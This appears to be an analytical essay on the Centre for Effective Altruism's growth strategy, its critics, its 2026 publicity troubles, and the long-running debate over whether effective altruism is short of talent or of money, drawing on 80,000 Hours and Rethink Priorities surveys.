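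One persistent critic on the Forum argues that CEA has been too optimistic about growth before. In October 2023, CEA estimated that projects in the middle of the funnel had grown by 68% in a year, and those for newcomers by 30%. The critic pointed out that Forum use and conference attendance had declined. CEA replied that its margins of error had been wide and that the estimate covered more than the kind of work CEA does. It no longer uses that method, and the 2025 figures are based on much firmer counts.

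They are also easier to achieve than the 2021 target, when CEA planned to interview recruits about their reasoning before counting them. The nearest equivalent in the new report is the number of highly engaged members at the groups CEA supports. It rose by about half, from about 236 to 359, which is encouraging but starts from a small base. In January 2026, CEA hired a director to build up its evaluation work. When a reader asked about the effect on careers and donations, he replied that measuring it was a top priority and that he was still learning.

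For 2026, CEA set a growth target of 10% for each of these four tiers, well below their growth in 2025. It added a tier for leaders and another, with a target of 15%, for people who have only heard of effective altruism. It chose modest targets because it wanted to spend the year preparing for much faster growth from 2027, when its main aim would be to get more people to make contributions on the scale of a career change.

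### Growth and open inquiry

Harri Besceli, who ran the Community Building Grants from 2018 to 2021, also worried about career changes. In *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, Besceli (2026) recalled that he had judged groups mainly by members who went on to promising jobs. This gave organisers giving career advice a reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise, whether or not those jobs suited them. He now considers this a mistake. He argued that "How can I do the most good?" is no longer an open question if community builders have already decided where people should end up.

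Besceli thought the movement was dying in a way that CEA could not detect with its tiers. Experienced members called themselves "EA-adjacent", stayed away from local groups and rarely wrote on the Forum. He blamed this partly on a funnel that offered them nothing more once they had found the right job. He wanted CEA to start with these experienced members and build outwards.

McCurdy replied that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone", and asked for evidence of particular harm. Tristan Katz, another commenter, compared organisers to science teachers, who explain settled results and still encourage students to question them. Critics answered that the movement's conclusions about AI and the long-term future are far less settled than cell biology, and Katz agreed that economics might be a closer comparison. Richard Chappell accepted that growth is good only if the community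 works well, but pointed out that if it does, forgoing growth would be a very large loss.

Besceli's evidence for decline is mostly the behaviour of people he knows, along with a Twitter poll. The 2024 EA Survey, which James Herbert cited in the discussion, found that satisfaction was stable overall but lower among people who had joined earlier, though they were no less likely to expect to stay. These results partly support Besceli, but the survey came too early to show any effect of the growth strategy. His account of the incentives is stronger, because he set them himself, and CEA's plans for 2027 would put more weight on the same kind of measure.

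He also argued that FTX had damaged trust, and that CEA was treating the damage as an image problem. Robinson has gone beyond messaging. When Manifund, a charitable funding platform, hired Caroline Ellison, who had been to prison over the FTX fraud, Robinson publicly objected and said CEA would not give Manifund a platform at its events for the foreseeable future. He added that "nobody runs EA, including CEA". He has also apologised for serious mistakes in how CEA handled the sexual harassment of an employee. CEA did not investigate the harassment until she raised the matter herself.

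### Unplanned publicity in 2026

CEA's communications work has progressed more slowly than its growth. CEA began 2025 with one full-time communications employee, aimed for seven, and ended the year with three after five hires and three departures. It relaunched the main website and published short profiles of effective altruists. Early that year, Rethink Priorities found that people who knew of effective altruism mostly viewed it favourably, much as they had a year before, and Robinson did not claim credit for this. He expected the main test in 2026 to be *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX. When Forum user siobhanball raised the subject, CEA's head of media relations said the team was already planning its response.

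A larger test came in September 2026. After prominent figures in AI called for slower development, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described organisations linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) asked whether the attacks would neutralise the movement or give it its biggest platform yet.

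In the Forum thread *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, a conservative effective altruist called the attacks the worst public relations crisis in the movement's history and asked where CEA was. CEA's media relations manager replied that the team was taking the situation seriously and offered to explain its work by email. Some commenters thought that answering would only prolong the attacks. Another commenter noted that visits to the movement's Wikipedia page had risen much less than after the collapse of FTX, although people who repeat slogans on social media may not look things up.

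One participant estimated that CEA had spent $0.8–0.9 million on marketing and communications in 2025, about 4% of its budget, and suggested raising this to 10% or even 15%, mostly by moving money from events. CEA says it lacks suitable staff rather than money, and it wants people who already understand effective altruism well. The participant wondered whether agencies, contractors or national groups could do some of the work instead.

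By November, Robinson was treating the attention as an opportunity. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, he said people were now curious about the movement and CEA could explain its ideas better. He said the movement was "on an up", citing attendance at October's EA Global in New York. He also said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety.

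The attacks gave effective altruism the kind of publicity Cotton-Barratt had warned about, because they made millions of people aware of it while encouraging many of them to dislike it. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) took comfort from coverage in *The Economist* and wrote that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. That may not be true of people who first heard of the movement from the Pentagon.

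## Whether people or money are scarcer

CEA's theory of change ends in two kinds of contribution, careers and donations, and CEA has to decide how much effort to put into each. It should concentrate on recruiting and keeping suitable people if they are scarcer than money, and spend more time on donors and fundraising if money is scarcer. Since 2015, effective altruists have debated which is scarcer, and CEA's priorities have changed along with the debate.

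### Two kinds of shortage

In *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calls a cause talent constrained if one more paid worker with a particular skill would achieve much more there than a donation equal to their salary. He calls it funding constrained if extra money can buy substantial progress. The EA Forum page *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the difference with two ten-person organisations. One has $5 million a year but has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable to hire. The other has less than $1 million and has heard from several good candidates it cannot afford.

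An organisation can also face both shortages at once. Suppose a charity trains nurses. It is short of money, because another $100,000 for travel and equipment would let its present trainers teach 50 more nurses a year, while other charities would train only 20 with the same money. It is also short of people, because it could teach 150 more nurses if it spent the $100,000 on another good trainer, but good trainers are very hard to find.

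The example also estimates the dollar value of a trainer the charity already has. If she left, the 150 nurses she teaches would go untaught, but the charity could teach 50 others by spending her salary on travel and equipment. It would need $200,000 in donations to make up for the remaining 100. 80,000 Hours later asked real organisations for figures like this.

### The argument of 2015

Money was scarce at first. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalled that around 2012 many people were interested but none had much money, and that 80,000 Hours paid salaries of about £15,000. By 2015 he thought the shortage had reversed and too many people were planning to earn to give.

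Todd drew his evidence mostly from conversations with people in each field. GiveWell would direct tens of millions of dollars to any new charity that met its criteria. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for AI safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, the amount it thought was needed to fund the remaining good proposals. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedicine how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher, the lowest answer was about £100,000 and two were in the millions. The main exception was factory farming, where campaign groups had keen volunteers but no money to employ them.

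He expected the imbalance to grow. Many people earning to give had just started their careers, and he estimated that their donations would rise about tenfold within a couple of years. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion but was still spending only tens of millions a year. He knew of nothing that would increase the number of skilled workers as quickly.

He makes his most interesting argument in a footnote to the article. Donors can easily check whether a charity has delivered malaria nets, but not whether a researcher is making progress on a vague problem. For that kind of work, they need people they trust who share their aims, and once they have funded all of them, more money achieves little. On this view, CEA's work is valuable because it produces trusted people, whom donors can't simply hire on the open market.

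Todd also conceded that anyone can help to fill a funding gap, while only a few people can fill any particular job. He accepted that someone can give away 30% of their income much more easily than 30% of their working week. He also granted that a donor who thinks cash transfers to very poor people are the best way to help should regard money as the main constraint, because such programmes can absorb huge sums.

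### The price of a recent hire

In 2017 and 2018, 80,000 Hours surveyed senior people at effective altruism organisations, mostly at an annual leaders' meeting in California. It published the results in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) and *2018 talent gaps survey* (2018). The central question was how much money an organisation would need today to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work anywhere for three years.

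| Measure | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| Talent constraint, mean score from 0 to 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Funding constraint, mean score from 0 to 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These are very large sums for jobs such as research assistant and events organiser. In other answers, respondents also valued people over money, but by a smaller margin. In 2017, they thought on average that doubling their funding would let them do 36% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants, adjusted for quality, would let them do 48% more.

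Only 38 people took part in 2017 and 37 in 2018, and not all of them answered every question. They worked for organisations inside the movement, so the sample left out charities such as the Against Malaria Foundation, where money matters most. Many answered off the top of their heads, and in 2017 several answered one of the harder questions in reverse. 80,000 Hours described the 2018 values as very similar to those of 2017, although the median for a senior hire had tripled and the mean had fallen. Answers varied so widely, from under $400,000 to $20 million, that the two years' values may still count as similar.

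In *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019), 80,000 Hours said mistakes had probably inflated the figures, but it also suggested how some of them might be right. Suppose managing any new employee takes $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year. A candidate who produces $150,000 of value is then worth $50,000 to the organisation, and one who produces $110,000 is worth $10,000, so a 36% difference in output becomes a fivefold difference in net value. Retaining someone also avoids another search, which can take more than a year.

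A more damaging possibility is that the organisations could raise money easily. In the nursing example, suppose donors have been so generous that the best uses for money are already funded, and another $100,000 would train only ten more nurses. Losing the trainer would mean 140 fewer nurses, and making up for them would take $1.4 million. Her value in dollars has risen sevenfold, though she is no better at her job. High answers may therefore show that these organisations had little use for more donations, which is a reason to give elsewhere but a much weaker reason to think their staff are exceptional.

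Two respondents to the 2017 survey gave reasons why organisations desperate for staff might not solve the problem by paying more. One guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%, because existing staff would need the same raise. The other said that suitable people "just don't really exist".

### Able people who could not find work

80,000 Hours saw that its message was causing confusion. In *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, published in late 2018, it explained that fields usually lack people with specific skills, not talented people in general. AI safety, for instance, needed machine learning researchers who understood the long-term problem and people who could run a small non-profit. The narrower the requirements, the fewer applicants meet them, so a field can be severely short of people even while its organisations reject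 a great many applicants. An organisation with enough money and applicants might also be unable to grow because its managers had no time.

The shortages also varied by cause. *EA doesn't have a talent gap*, a Forum post from 2018, suggested that money was scarcer in poverty work and people were scarcer in animal work. Three years earlier, Todd had said the opposite about work on factory farming. Either the field had changed or the two authors had consulted different experts.

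*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous Forum post from early 2019, describes the job search of someone for whom the clarification came too late. The author had ranked 16th among some 6,000 German medical students and published eight papers. Over a year, the author spent almost 300 hours applying for 20 positions, including three at CEA, and received no offers. The post sums up the message as "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people". According to *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, the author had taken talk of talent gaps to mean that any generally capable person would find such a job fairly easily.

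The applicant abandoned three of the 20 applications, and two more were speculative approaches to organisations that had not advertised. But the applicant knew several other people with similar records who had each applied for at least five positions and failed every time. 80,000 Hours estimated that these organisations had only 20 to 40 openings a year. Muehlhauser's *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* describes Open Philanthropy's large 2018 recruitment round as one of its top priorities for the year. The round led to five hires.

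80,000 Hours' explanation accounts for most of this, but it doesn't fit very well with its own observation that some jobs attracted so many good applicants that the employer couldn't distinguish between the best ones. If the best candidates are that close, losing the first choice should cost the employer very little, far less than $450,000.

*EA is vetting-constrained* (2019) argued instead that the movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of talented people, but too few grantmaking staff to assess new organisations. It estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations could put both the money and the people to use. Grantmakers lacked the staff to assess them, so they gave to established organisations that needed the money less. One startup had approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which kept postponing its decision.

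A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supports community building, replied that her committee had received fewer applications than expected and had time to assess more. The committee had funded roughly a quarter of them, and she was reasonably confident that about half were not good enough. A year later the fund was still receiving only about a dozen applications per round. She thought the real shortage was of mentoring and efforts to find new projects. This is strong evidence against the vetting theory for community building, though she said other fields might differ.

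CEA's own survey of 33 leaders and staff in the summer of 2019 supports her. Scores for funding and talent constraints had hardly moved in a year, and the other limits respondents mentioned most often were management and the capacity to train new people. One organisation said it could hire more researchers if it could supervise them. This is still a shortage of people, but CEA could not quickly relieve it by recruiting students, because new graduates need to be managed for years before they can manage others.

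### From too much money to too few donors

By 2021, Todd thought money had become even more plentiful relative to people. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism. In a talk, *The growth of effective altruism*, he estimated that the total had grown almost fivefold since 2015. It grew mainly because Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, became richer and because FTX was founded. Todd warned that the total could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

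Dividing Todd's total by Ben West's estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 engaged members gives roughly $18 million to $31 million per member. If the total were a fifth of that, there would still be about $4 million to $6 million each. But nearly all of this was wealth that a few donors were expected to give away over decades, and much of it depended on share prices.

Sempere (2022), in *Measure is unceasing*, put the movement's expected money at close to $50 billion at its peak, based on a Forbes estimate that Bankman-Fried had $24 billion in mid-2022. Almost half of that money therefore depended on one man and his companies. When FTX collapsed, the movement lost his future donations as well as the money that Effective Ventures paid back. It could then afford fewer experienced managers, although they were no more common than before.

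In its 2017 work, 80,000 Hours asked 22 donors to organisations like CEA about their plans. Together they expected to increase their giving from $11.1 million to $38.7 million a year within five years, but some of those forecasts depended on volatile startups that the donors had founded. Open Philanthropy would generally pay no more than half of an organisation's budget, so the organisations needed other donors to match it. Under that rule, gaining or losing a dollar from another donor can change an organisation's budget by two dollars.

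### How CEA's priorities followed

CEA moved away from fundraising while people seemed scarcer than money. It first closed its advice service for wealthy donors, then separated from Giving What We Can and EA Funds in 2020. Dalton had other reasons for the separation, so it does not prove that CEA thought donations were unimportant, but afterwards CEA concentrated on people and relied on others to raise money.

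Robinson took a different view. In 2025 CEA named the concentration of funding as a major bottleneck for the movement and merged with EA Funds again. The merger brought back a way for many smaller donors to fund work that a single large foundation might overlook or drop. CEA still said staffing was the biggest limit on its own work. The two positions are compatible because a movement can have enough money in total and still be in danger if most of it comes from one source.

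Opinion among the movement's leaders was similarly mixed. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered 25 people at a meeting of community-building organisations. Eleven organisations said they could together use another $86 million in the following year before their spending became half as cost-effective. Respondents also rated leadership as the most valuable skill to recruit, and on average valued filling a senior role at $1.45 million to their organisation.

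Rethink Priorities also asked how much better the first-choice candidate was than the second, a question the earlier surveys had missed. The average answers were about $89,000 for a junior role and $455,000 for a senior one. These figures are much lower than the old ones and probably more useful to most job seekers, since someone else will usually take the job if they don't. However, several participants said they had felt rushed, and the organisers had chosen guests partly for their expertise in branding and funding.

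Respondents estimated that a new member with the potential of a typical junior hire was worth about $2 million to the movement as a whole. CEA's 2021 recruitment plan implied a cost of $20,000 or somewhat more per person. If both figures were right and described the same sort of person, CEA would have been getting a roughly hundredfold return. A return that high is a good reason to suspect that at least one figure is wrong or that they describe different sorts of people.

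### Who benefits from the money

Some critics complain that effective altruists' money increasingly pays for effective altruism organisations. They might worry because many of the leaders surveyed in 2018 worked on community building themselves, and the median leader thought a donation to the EA Community Fund did 20 times as much good as one to the Global Health and Development Fund. 80,000 Hours had acknowledged in 2017 that people who worked on community building could be expected to rate it highly.

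It checked the 2018 result with 13 people working on global poverty or animal welfare. Their median answer still put community building ahead of global health, but only by a factor of three. The leaders in the 2024 survey wanted about 10% of the movement's money spent on community building. The best reply to the complaint is CEA's estimate that most grant money from 2012 to 2023 went to global health, although a twelve-year total cannot show whether the movement's own share has been rising.

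The flotation of Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, has made the question more pressing. By late 2026, effective altruists expected very large donations from shareholders who had pledged to give away part of their wealth. Such expectations can fail, as they did when Bankman-Fried's fortune, which had looked secure in mid-2022, collapsed that November. How much of the Anthropic money reaches the causes effective altruists favour will depend on whether donors are free to sell their shares, whether the price holds up, and whether they choose those causes.

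If the money does arrive, the old shortage of people may return quickly. The leaders surveyed in 2024 thought the movement should spend about 12% of its funds each year. At that rate, $1 billion of new donations would provide $120 million in the first year, more than the total extra money the eleven community-building organisations said they could use well. Global health programmes could use far more, but newer fields would need grantmakers to assess proposals and experienced people to run the projects.
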